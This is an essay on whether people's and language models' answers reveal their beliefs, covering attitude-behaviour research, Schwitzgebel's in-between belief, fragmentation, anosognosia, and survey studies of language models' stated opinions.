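Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, calls the study relatively robust but says that nobody could repeat it today. LaPiere's study does show that the letters were a very poor guide to how businesses would treat a Chinese couple. But LaPiere did not match each letter with the person who had served the couple, so the study can't show how often one person said one thing and did another.

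### When attitudes predict behaviour

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their behaviour, and found an average correlation of about 0.15. If attitudes and behaviour both follow a bell curve, this means that about 55 of every 100 people with an above-average attitude also score above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or barely related to what people did than closely related to it.

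Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38, which raises the 55 to about 62. In 2006 Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found that attitudes predicted later behaviour better when people could recall them easily and when they stayed stable. Direct experience, confidence, and having thought about information relevant to the behaviour also helped. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant for years can therefore predict her own next visit better than someone who has only read the menu.

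The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In 1979 Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard compared married women's attitudes with whether they used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of 0.08 with use. The correlation rose to 0.32 for attitudes to oral contraceptives, 0.53 for attitudes to using them, and 0.57 for attitudes to using them in the next two years. The weakest correlation makes sense because a woman can approve of birth control while trying to have a baby.

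Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned this into a rule that researchers should measure attitude and behaviour at the same level of detail, matching the action, its target, the setting and the time. LaPiere's letter breaks the rule because he asked about a whole race, whereas the clerks dealt with two particular guests. Ajzen and Fishbein also held that what people do depends on what others expect of them, so a clerk may do what his manager wants, whatever his own opinion. Ajzen later added that behaviour also depends on how much control people think they have.

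These results leave room for people who really are divided. In *A New Explanation for the Attitude-Behavior Inconsistency Based on the Contextualized Attitude*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2023) used brain recordings to argue that people's attitudes while reading about events differ from those they report afterwards on a questionnaire. They attribute the questionnaire answers mainly to analysis and the immediate reactions mainly to quick responses. Inferring an attitude from an electrical signal takes some interpretation, but philosophers have described cases in which the division would be obvious without brain recordings.

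### Juliet and Ben

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and will sincerely defend this view against anyone. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white or Asian student does, although her black students make good points just as often. This affects her marking and how she leads discussions. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, but she can't be on guard all the time.

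Another of his characters, Ben, reads an e-mail saying that the bridge he drives over to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual, remembers the closure when he sees it, and does the same the day after. He also forgets to leave home earlier, and asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning because he hasn't noticed that his new route goes past the shop.

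Juliet and Ben answer sincerely, unlike the café owner who lies about a bridge's safety to protect his business. They have also thought about the question, unlike a person who ticks a box without thinking. Juliet's answer has as good a claim as any sincere answer to count as a report of a belief.

The case is invented, and real evidence of people like her is harder to get. Many white people tell researchers that they are not prejudiced, yet experiments find landlords discriminating against applicants with Arab or Black names. This is the reverse of LaPiere's result, in which the answers were less tolerant than the behavior. But the landlords who discriminate may not be the people who say they are unprejudiced, just as LaPiere's clerks may not have been the people who wrote the letters.

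### Can a reaction-time test find Juliet?

Psychologists have tried to measure reactions like Juliet's directly. In the best-known method, the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share a key, and black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings switch. If someone is consistently faster in the first round, researchers infer that she associates pleasant things more strongly with white faces than with black faces. Schwitzgebel expects that Juliet would be faster in the first round.

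Scores on such tests correlate only modestly with what people say about their attitudes (0.24 in a 2005 meta-analysis). The tests may detect something people do not report, or they may be poor tests. To find out, researchers compare the scores with behaviour, and the results have given little support for using the tests to judge individuals. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues found that the tests predicted racial and ethnic discrimination no better than simple direct questions did.

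In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 reports covering about 36,000 people. Implicit and direct measures each helped to predict behaviour towards other groups, but only slightly. The results also varied greatly with the quality of the method. The average correlation between test and behaviour was 0.37 in 13 studies that closely matched the two and met several other standards, but 0.02 in six studies that met few of these standards. The higher figure is some evidence that the tests can measure something relevant to behaviour, though the 13 studies are a small and favourable selection.

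Even at a correlation of 0.37, only about 62 of every 100 people with above-average scores would discriminate more than average. A dean who suspected that a professor was like Juliet would do better to have her mark some essays with the students' names and some without. Another 2019 meta-analysis, by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, covered nearly 500 studies and found that various procedures changed people's implicit scores without producing matching changes in behaviour.

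These findings count against treating the test as a measure of what somebody really believes. They count much less against the possibility of someone like Juliet, because Schwitzgebel describes a whole pattern of bias in what surprises her and in how she marks, hires and converses. He also notes that a biased score alone might not justify calling a person racist in the way she is.

### Eating the poisoned soup

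People can also say bizarre things while behaving normally. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term "schizophrenia", noticed that some of his patients lived by two accounts of reality, which he called double bookkeeping. A man could insist that he was an emperor and still do menial work around the hospital. The psychologist Louis Sass describes a patient who says that the doctors and nurses are trying to poison her but happily eats the food they bring.

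Many patients do act on their delusions, for example by barricading doors, moving house or refusing to eat. Others may act on a delusion one week and ignore it the next. Double bookkeeping therefore describes some patients but not delusion in general.

The patient might also have an ordinary reason for eating. Schwitzgebel calls such reasons excusing conditions and illustrates them with Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is thin and so tends to warn others. If he keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing them fall in, his silence is no evidence that he thinks the ice is thick. The patient may likewise be very hungry, think resistance is useless, or have lost much of her motivation through illness. But we would then expect her to eat with dread, or at least to try an unopened packet of biscuits first. If she asks for a second helping and complains that it needs salt, it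 is hard to explain her behavior in these ways.

Juliet has good evidence for what she says, but her conduct falls short of it. The patient acts more sensibly than she talks, and she has no good evidence for what she says. An account of belief that seems right about one may therefore be unconvincing about the other.

### Believing what one judges

The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler both say that people like Juliet believe what they judge to be true. They think belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and guides careful thought, so they don't count habits and automatic associations as beliefs. On their view, Juliet believes the races are equal because that is her considered judgment.

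Zimmerman supports this by arguing that it would be odd to call Ben ignorant, or to try to persuade him that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that we do criticise Ben for stupidly assuming it was open, and that we might remind him of the e-mail. We might praise Juliet's grasp of the research, but nobody who had watched her teach would praise her deep commitment to equality.

The patient raises a different problem for this view. She sincerely judges that the nurses are poisoning her, which suggests that she believes it. But she judges this despite the evidence, including hundreds of meals that did her no harm. If belief is the state that responds to evidence, her willingness to eat is a better candidate. Zimmerman and Gendler's reasons support their verdict about Juliet because sincere judgement and response to evidence point to the same belief in her case. They point to opposite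 beliefs in the patient's case, so a defender of the view has to choose which matters.

If we define belief as sincere judgement, an answer is excellent evidence of belief, because a listener needs to know only that the speaker understood the question and meant what she said. But we then learn much less from knowing what somebody believes. A student choosing a course would learn that Juliet believes in equality, but not how Juliet would mark her essays.

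### Believing what one acts on

The philosopher David Hunter takes the opposite side. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. On his view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent even though she rejects this belief as false, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Hunter calls such beliefs alienated.

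Juliet's students have good reason to favor this verdict, since her habits affect them far more than her lectures on equality do. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Jack Marley-Payne also opposes the view that people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. He argues that such conflicts show that either the link to speech or the link to action can be part of what belief is, but not both. On his view, LaPiere was right to give more weight to the welcome a hotelier gave than to the letter he wrote.

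Schwitzgebel admits that he would pick Hunter's verdict if he had to give a simple answer, but he thinks it leaves out too much. Hardly anyone would say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false." Schwitzgebel compares this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's famous paradoxical sentence, "It's raining but I don't believe that it is." Juliet also does many things that an ordinary racist would not, such as arguing for equality, reacting with shock to open racism, and sometimes rereading a black student's essay to check that she has been fair.

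Hunter concludes that the patient believes the food is safe, which explains why she empties the bowl after the nurses leave. However, she may also telephone her brother for help, write to the police and lie awake worrying about the kitchen. These are also actions and reactions, and they make sense if she thinks somebody is poisoning her. Even her eating is compatible with that belief, because she may have a second delusion, such as that poison cannot hurt her.

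On Hunter's approach, an answer has little special weight as evidence of belief. Juliet's "yes" is good evidence of which side she will take in a debate, and the patient's accusation is good evidence that she will repeat it tomorrow. But to learn whether they believe what they say, we would have to watch how they act.

In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Darrell Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet may believe different things at different times. He argues that our confidence can be highly sensitive to context, so someone may really think that death is not bad until he is about to die. This works well for Ben, who is sure that the bridge is closed when he reads the e-mail but does not keep it in mind in the car. Schwitzgebel objects that this account does not tell us what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. She may also undervalue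 an essay on racial equality while agreeing with every word of its conclusion, so her answers and actions can conflict at the same moment. The same is true of the patient who talks about poison between spoonfuls.

### Alief

Gendler also explains the contradictory behavior, rather than just trusting what people say. She attributes it to an alief, an automatic, habitual state that can conflict with a belief. In one of her examples, a man standing on a glass floor high above the ground trembles, although he knows the floor will hold him. Gendler says that he believes he is safe but has an alief that he is in danger. Juliet likewise has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

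This describes the man on the glass floor very well, and Schwitzgebel agrees that he believes the floor is solid. His fear affects little else he does, since he would let his children walk on the floor and wouldn't advise the owners to close it. Juliet's bias is much broader, because it affects what she infers about people as well as how she feels. Her judgement that one applicant is cleverer than another seems too sophisticated to be a reaction like trembling.

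Gendler separates alief from belief because beliefs change with evidence and aliefs change with habit. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference, since automatic reactions can also change with evidence. If he parks in a new place, he may immediately and automatically start walking in the right direction after work. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" soon reacts to it differently. Juliet's bias would probably weaken too if she met enough brilliant black students. Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study in which implicit prejudice fell sharply during Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Considered opinions can also be very hard to change. He suspects that many liberals, including Juliet, would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared.

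The distinction fits the patient even less well. She states her delusion in full sentences, defends it and may plan around it, so it isn't an alief of the usual kind. It is also hard to say that she believes the food is poisoned and has an alief that it is safe, because she eats lunch deliberately too, and her alief would be the state that fits the evidence. Gendler would need a different explanation for her, but that is no objection to using the word "alief" for the man on the glass floor.

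Where the distinction between belief and alief holds, a person's answer is good evidence of the belief but poor evidence of the alief. We can learn whether the man believes the floor is safe by asking him, and predict how he will cross it by watching whether his knees shake.

### Neither yes nor no

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He thinks of a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel. Since a person can have some of these without the rest, "believes" is vague, like "tall". He compares Juliet to a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. It is most accurate to say when the computer crashes, but it is fair to call it stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, and not if a friend wants to print her dissertation.

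In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel says this way of thinking deliberately tidies our ordinary idea of belief, which he considers a bit confused. But he argues that his rivals should accept in-between cases too, because an inner state can play only part of the causal role of a belief, and a person's behaviour can fit an interpretation only roughly. Representationalists like to picture beliefs as sentences that are either in a box or out of it, but he thinks their theory doesn't require beliefs to be all-or-nothing.

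Being in between believing something and not believing it is different from being half sure of it. Suppose Juliet is hiring an office manager. She starts with even odds that a white applicant is capable, but odds of 1 to 3 that a black applicant is. Each then produces a reference that a capable person is three times as likely to get as an incapable one. Her odds rise to 3 to 1 for the white applicant and to even for the black applicant, so her credences are 0.75 and 0.5. We could detect this bias by watching whom she interviews. Yet in a seminar she would put her credence that the races are equally intelligent close to 1. If we assigned her an average credence of 0.5 on that question, we would wrongly expect her to hesitate in the seminar.

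A representationalist may object that this only describes Juliet's conflict. If one stored state produces her arguments and another produces her marks, we should find out what those states are and how they interact. Schwitzgebel replies that having a representation somewhere in the mind is not enough for belief, since early stages of vision contain representations that nobody would call beliefs. A state that guides only part of what she does would be an in-between case of belief. That seems a fair answer about the word "believes", but it leaves open the psychological question of what produces her arguments and her marks and how those causes interact. Someone who wants to change Juliet's marking needs an answer to that question.

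Ben's case raises a further problem for Schwitzgebel, because it is natural for Ben's wife to say, "You know the bridge is closed." Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, but Schwitzgebel has to say that Ben knows the bridge is closed and is only in between believing and not believing it. Schwitzgebel accepts this because he takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief a tendency. Those who find this hard to accept can say that Ben believed it all along but forgot to use that belief, a description that fits Ben better than Juliet.

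Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his verdict. If believing something were just sincerely judging it true, Juliet could check her opinions, find them admirable and conclude that nothing was wrong with her. He says he values his family above his work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and is more pleased by his growing reputation than by his son's success at school. Asked whether he really believes family matters more, he answers, "kind of". *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* later argues more generally that a demanding idea of belief expresses our values better and encourages people to examine themselves.

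This argument is strong for Juliet, who might otherwise become complacent, but weaker for the patient, who is in no danger of that. Her doctors need to know whether she is frightened, whether she will stop eating and whether she might attack a nurse. "In between" reasonably describes her if she keeps accusing the nurses but still enjoys their soup, but her doctors can't learn any of those things from it. Schwitzgebel would agree, since he wants a detailed description to replace the yes-or-no answer.

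The dispute continues partly because we use the word "believe" both to report what people would say and to explain and predict what they do, a distinction Schwitzgebel draws in his 2017 blog post *two roles for belief attribution*. Normally the word can do both at once. If I tell you that Ann believes the meeting is at two, you can expect her to say so and to turn up then. With Juliet and the patient, we have to give up one of these uses or qualify what we say. If we already know what they say and how they behave, we may not lose much by leaving the word out.

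On the in-between verdict, an answer is good evidence of some of a person's dispositions, and how well it indicates the rest depends on the subject. When Ann tells us the time of a meeting, we can usually rely on her to act accordingly, but people's habits take much longer to match what they say about equality, marriage or God. Davidson and Jaccard found that narrower questions predict behaviour better. Juliet says that the races are equally intelligent, but if a colleague asks her which of her new students look promising, she may sincerely give a list with no black students on it. The patient who tells her doctor that the kitchen is poisoning her could just as sincerely tell the woman in the next bed that the soup is better than yesterday's.

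## Can someone believe a thing under one question and not under another?

Juliet and the patient who accuses her nurses give answers that clash with what they do. People's answers can also clash with each other, even when the subject is harmless and nobody has a motive to mislead. If you ask your friends for an English word that ends in "mt", many will give up. If you then ask them whether "dreamt" is one, they will say yes at once. They learned the word and its spelling years ago, so it is odd that they couldn't answer the first question.

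Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this puzzle to argue that a list of a person's beliefs cannot explain what she will say. If the list includes the belief that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", she should be able to name such a word, and if the list leaves it out, she should hesitate when someone mentions "dreamt". Elga and Rayo replace the list with an "access table", which pairs each task with the information the person can use for it straight away. Part of the table for one of these friends might look like this.

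| Task | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Write "dreamt" in a letter | It is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Say whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | It is |
| Name an English word ending in "mt" | None |

Once she solves the puzzle, only the table's entry for naming a word changes. She has learned nothing new about English, but she can now use what she already knew for another purpose. Elga and Rayo compare this to a telephone directory sorted by number. It contains the same entries as an ordinary directory, but hackers in the early 1980s valued it because it let them find a name from a number.

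Another of their examples is Jack, who seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately says she lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't say. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't call her name through her door.

Jack may have no belief about the matter until he hears her name, but something already in his mind explains why he then answers so easily. In this he differs from a villager who has no belief about a footbridge until someone asks and he goes to look. Elga and Rayo object that a description of Jack without this earlier state would leave out his memories. We could call the state a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, but we would then have to specify which questions make him recall it, and that specification would be an access table.

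### Why one set of credences is not enough

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also give a mathematical reason for using a table. Suppose a woman has a single credence in each sentence, and write q(A) for her credence in A. If A obviously implies B, she should be at least as confident of B as of A. For instance, she should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But a long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps, from A₁ to A₂ and so on to Aₙ. If her credences respect every step, then

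q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

She must therefore be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the starting point. If she is certain of the axioms, she must be certain of every theorem provable from them, including those nobody has thought of. Real people are not like this, but a theory that dropped the requirement altogether would allow her to be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny".

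Elga and Rayo's solution gives each row of the table its own coherent set of credences. When a person turns her attention to the next step of a proof, its obvious consequences become available to her, so she can reach the theorem, but only by working through the steps. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a theory without fragments might also solve the problem, by restricting how a person's credences change as she thinks.

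On their theory, a person should choose the option with the best expected result according to the credences for her present situation. They imagine that Dr Watson has a few seconds to solve a hard logic problem and stop a bomb from exploding, and that the solution is on a note beside him. If he were certain of every logical truth, he would have no reason to look at the note. On a theory that allows him to be unsure of the solution, looking can be the best choice.

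A bet or a scoring rule therefore measures a person's credence under particular conditions. Someone doing a crossword might honestly bet heavily against there being a word ending in "mt", and just as honestly bet the other way as soon as a friend says "dreamt".

### Nassau Street and the railway

A person's beliefs can also contradict each other without her noticing. In 1982, David Lewis, who proposed the principles for interpreting Karl, gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis explained that they belonged to overlapping fragments of his belief system, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about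 the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel, so neither fragment contradicted itself. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

This is an example of fragmentation, the view that one agent's beliefs are stored in separate parts, and that different questions and tasks use different parts. Elga and Rayo's version is more cautious, because an access table does not specify how the brain stores anything.

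If a visitor had asked Lewis on Monday which way Nassau Street ran, and on Tuesday which way the railway ran, she would have concluded that he thought they met at roughly a right angle, but he would have denied it. Each answer would have been good evidence of a belief he held, but her conclusion from the two together would have been wrong. An interpreter who followed Davidson's advice to look for consistency might instead have mistakenly dismissed one of the answers as a slip of the tongue.

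Calling such a person confused does not tell an observer enough to predict what they will do. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but confidently helps an artist to draw a fat man with no beard. She does not hesitate over either task, so calling her unsure would be misleading. Saying that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he did not would fail to distinguish her from a witness who picked clean-shaven men and described a bearded one. A detective who knew only that both witnesses had contradictory beliefs could not predict whom either would pick. Calling their beliefs "in-between", as Schwitzgebel does with Juliet's, would not help him either.

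### Is belief itself relative to a question?

The philosophers Seth Yalcin (2018) and Daniel Hoek (2022) treat belief as relative to a question. They treat a question as a way of dividing the possibilities into groups, one for each answer. "Is the railway parallel to the street?" divides the ways Princeton could be into two groups. Someone has a belief relative to that question if she has ruled out one of the groups. She may have a belief relative to one question and none relative to another, even if her answer to the first logically settles the second.

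Suppose a villager believes that a footbridge will hold anyone who crosses on foot. It follows that the bridge will hold a woman carrying a double bass, but he may never have distinguished walkers with double basses from other walkers. On this view, he can have the general belief without yet believing that the bridge will hold her. If she asks him whether it will, he has to distinguish possibilities he had not distinguished before, and he may even start to doubt the general belief.

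Hoek applies the idea to action. A choice raises certain questions, and a person's beliefs guide her choice by answering them. This plausibly explains why Ben, who had read that his bridge was closed, drove towards it the next morning. Setting off for work raised the question of whether he was late, and he didn't consider which bridges were open.

Yalcin's and Hoek's questions resemble those that Gabriel Marcel described in 1918, in that each has a set of options of which exactly one is true. But some differences in what people can do don't correspond neatly to differences between such questions. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who cannot say how a slot is tilted, or turn a card to match it, but who posts the card through the slot without error. The question in each case seems to be how the slot is tilted, and only her way of answering changes. Cyclists are a more ordinary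 example. Every competent cyclist usually begins a right turn by steering left, but most say the opposite when asked to explain how they turn. It is simpler to give steering and explaining separate rows in a table than to insist that they answer different questions.

### Patients who deny their own paralysis

A stroke can paralyse one side of the body, a condition called hemiplegia. Some patients with hemiplegia also have anosognosia, a failure to recognise one's own disorder. They claim that they can raise the paralysed arm or climb stairs, and a few insist that they have just moved when they have not. Anosognosia provides evidence about fragmentation because some patients' answers depend on how an examiner asks about their paralysis.

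*Anosognosia for plegia* (Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith, 2004) reports a study of 64 patients with hemiplegia. The examiner asked patients to rate their present ability at tasks that need both hands or both legs, from nought (unable to do the task at all) to ten (able to do it as well as usual). For example, he asked how well the patient could tie a knot "in your present state", and how well he himself could tie one if he were in the patient's present state. Some patients overrated how well they could do a task, but not how well the examiner could do it in their state.

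A patient who rated his own ability at nine and the examiner's at two seems to have information about his paralysis that he can use only when the question is about somebody else. Marcel and colleagues took the difference as a sign of split awareness. The wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both questions mentioned the patient's "present state", which hinted that something might be wrong. Pride is harder to rule out, because a patient who knows he is paralysed may find it easier to say that the examiner couldn't tie a knot than to say that he can't. He would then have the same information when answering both questions but answer only one of them honestly.

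Another possibility is that the patient's awareness changed between the questions. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025), a review of how doctors test for the disorder, warns that a patient may answer appropriately and be unaware again moments later. An examiner could check this by alternating the two forms of the question several times. If awareness merely comes and goes, patients should overrate the examiner about as often as they overrate themselves.

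The split does not appear in every group of patients. Aimola Davies, White and Davies report in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* that Anna Berti and colleagues used a similar procedure in 1996 and found no difference between the two forms of question. Only about nine of the 34 patients in that study had anosognosia, so it could easily have missed a difference that affects only a minority. *Mentalizing the body* compared 15 patients who denied their paralysis with 15 other stroke patients and 15 healthy people, and found that the patients in denial were worse than both other groups at taking a third-person perspective. Some may therefore be unable to use the examiner's imagined situation to reach a better answer. Patients may find it easier to see themselves from outside on video. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two who became aware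 of their paralysis after watching themselves this way, one of them 89 days after the stroke.

### Different questions about the same arm

Patients can also recognise their paralysis without recognising what it prevents them from doing. According to figures given by Aimola Davies and colleagues, 12 of the 42 patients with damage to the right side of the brain in Marcel and colleagues' study were unaware that their arm was paralysed, but 22 failed to appreciate the consequences for everyday activities. Of the 22 patients with damage to the left side, none were unaware of the paralysis and three failed to appreciate its consequences. In a case from 1988, an 89-year-old woman rated the strength of her left elbow and wrist at zero out of ten, and that of her left hip, knee and ankle at two. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if only people would let her, although she could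 not leave her wheelchair.

Patients' actions can reveal more awareness of their paralysis than their ratings of their own abilities do. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) gave 30 patients with damage to the right side of the brain a questionnaire about their abilities, then watched them attempt tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Someone who lifts a tray from the middle with his good hand has taken into account that the other hand won't help, even if he has just said that both hands work. Cocchini and colleagues concluded that a patient who explicitly denies his paralysis may still have insight into it. Beccherle and colleagues describe a later set of 40 test items, given to 131 patients. A statistical analysis identified explicit and implicit awareness as separate components.

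A person's answer can also depend on when the question is asked. D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, asked 16 paralysed patients, eight of whom had anosognosia, whether they could perform 20 actions that were impossible for them. They asked in an interview, just before the patient tried the action, during the attempt, and after it had failed. Patients who said yes also rated how well they could do it. The patients with anosognosia became more aware of their limits during the attempt.

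This is weaker evidence of fragmentation than it first appears, because attempting a task gives the patient new evidence. When he tries to lift a tray and his arm does not move, he may learn that he is paralysed, whereas the friend who hears "dreamt" learns nothing about English. Marcel and colleagues found that some patients noticed such failures and quickly forgot them, which suggests that they had difficulty keeping the new belief.

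But D'Imperio and colleagues also made half of the actions dangerous, and awareness improved more with the dangerous ones. For example, they paired lifting a tray of glasses with moving a full pan from a gas ring. The patient's arm fails in much the same way in both, so the pan gives him little extra evidence that his arm is paralysed. The danger may have made information he already had easier to use. It may also have made him more careful about what he claimed, as a large bet might. The study had only eight such patients, so it is hard to tell.

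### Are fragments just a redescription?

Whenever somebody answers one question well and another badly, an observer can say that the answers came from different fragments of the mind. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that this only redescribes what needs explaining. He imagines Magellan, who has the same sort of inconsistent beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street as Lewis had about Nassau Street and the railway. A defender of fragmentation will say that Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment that contains it is active. But she can only explain "active" by saying that he is then disposed to act on the beliefs in that fragment. Her explanation therefore reduces to the claim that Magellan acts as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act as if they are parallel.

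Psychologists can tell us more about when people remember things. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Oregon may do so after seeing the letters "Sal", and people retrieve a memory more easily if they have used it recently. Norby objects that we can predict behaviour from these findings without positing fragments. Nor do the findings suggest where one fragment ends and another begins. A picture of an octopus may remind a woman of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders, although she stores both in the same memory system.

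A defender could make the weaker claim that anyone with a belief acts on it in some circumstances. Norby replies that people also act in some circumstances on things they do not believe. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth were gold to keep the conversation going, although I know it isn't.

Elga and Rayo have a good answer to the gold tooth example. They deny that having information available for one task is enough for belief. They think it is appropriate to say that somebody believes something if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. I wouldn't tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth, or value the tooth at the price of gold, so my table predicts too little of that behaviour. A drawback of this answer is that there may be no definite fact about whether Jack believes that Beatrice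 Ogden lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo accept that the relation between beliefs and tables is messy.

They take the charge of triviality seriously, and require the tasks in a table to be broad enough to describe a person's behaviour systematically. A table with a separate row for every occasion would only record what the person did. A row for "finding the apartment when given the name" also covers requests that nobody has yet made. It predicts that Jack can deliver a parcel to Ms Ogden and complete the sentence "Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment …". The table also predicts that he will not recall her name when he has only the number. It would be wrong if he read "23-H" on a doorbell and said "Ah, Beatrice", whereas a mere redescription of his behaviour could not be wrong in this way.

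This defence works only if the observer writes the rows before she sees the next answer. If she adds a row whenever a prediction fails, Norby's objection applies in full. Even a good table doesn't explain why Jack can get from the name to the number but not from the number to the name, which a psychologist will want to know. The table has much the same status as the patterns in Dennett's printed dots. If four rows predict a hundred of Jack's answers, they have captured something about him, whatever the mechanism turns out to be.

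The research on paralysis meets this standard in places. D'Imperio and colleagues predicted that attempting an action would increase awareness, and that attempting a dangerous one would increase it more. But they based their predictions on earlier clinical work, which supports Norby's view that such predictions come from the detailed findings. Knowing only that a patient has anosognosia, nobody can safely predict that he will give the examiner a lower score than himself.

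### Asking in another way

An answer shows what information is available to someone under the question she was answering. Jack's silence about 23-H is good evidence that he cannot name his neighbour from her apartment number, but poor evidence that he has never learned where she lives. A different question can reveal knowledge that the first did not.

The question about "dreamt" supplies the word that the friend had failed to find, and somebody who agreed to everything would also say yes. Asking her whether "clomt" is an English word would help rule this out. D'Imperio and colleagues took a similar precaution by including four actions that patients could perform with the healthy hand. Repeating a question can also mislead, because patients in rehabilitation hear the same questions so often that some learn the expected answers.

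An examiner may also misjudge what the task in a question requires. Aimola Davies and colleagues asked a man whose right side was completely paralysed whether he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. He said yes, and then tied the knot with his left hand. Until he did so, his answer had looked like a clear case of overestimation, because the researchers had classed the task as two-handed.

Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner (2005), in *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia*, recommend combining general questions about paralysis with specific ones about two-handed and two-legged tasks, because the two reflect different kinds of unawareness. Which answer matters most depends on what the observer needs to predict, such as whether a patient will try to get out of bed alone. According to D'Imperio and colleagues, some patients who deny their paralysis still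 wait for help, as if they knew about it. Others try to stand, and may fall. Both groups answer "no" when asked "Are you paralysed?" The 89-year-old woman would have answered a question about her arm correctly, so a nurse who asked only that would have had no reason to watch the stairs.

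## Do a language model's answers show that it has beliefs?

Anyone who wants to know what a language model believes has little to go on except its answers, whereas the nurse can watch the stairs as well as question the patient. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and the companies that offer one as a chatbot train it further to answer questions. If we ask one for the capital of Afghanistan, it replies "Kabul". Mrs T's answer about McKinley was also correct, so a correct reply isn't enough to show belief, and we need to know what else goes with it.

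### Giving questionnaires to machines

Researchers first questioned models much as pollsters question people. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 models. A model gives a probability to every word it might produce next, so the researchers could see how likely it was to answer "A", "B" or another letter. The models, especially the small ones, tended to choose A whatever answer it stood for. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex could have made GPT-2, an early model, seem to represent a population with far too many women.

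When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over every order of the options, models without extra training in following instructions gave each option about the same probability. This happened both when the question was about sex, where Americans divide almost evenly, and when it was about having given birth in the past year, where most people answer no. The result looks like the random guessing that Converse suspected in voters, but the models had nothing to report, because a program has no sex and has never given birth. The study tested whether models' answers resemble those of any human population, and a model could fail that test and still have beliefs about Kabul.

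A model could at least have views on political questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used a popular test of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four possible answers and no neutral one. When ten models were allowed to respond as they liked, even the most compliant picked one of the four answers only about three quarters of the time, and four models never did. In 95 of a sample of 100 responses that picked none of the four answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

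Earlier researchers had usually solved this problem by ordering the models to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several such orders, including one saying that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die if the model did not pick an answer. Some models obeyed, and others answered less often when threatened. Small changes in wording also changed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements. We would conclude that a person who did that had no settled opinion on those statements.

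Some newer models give much more consistent answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when eight models responded repeatedly to 119 positions, a model disagreed with itself 13 per cent of the time on average, and with the other models 22 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself only 5 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 21 per cent of the time, so a single answer from it would not reliably predict its next.

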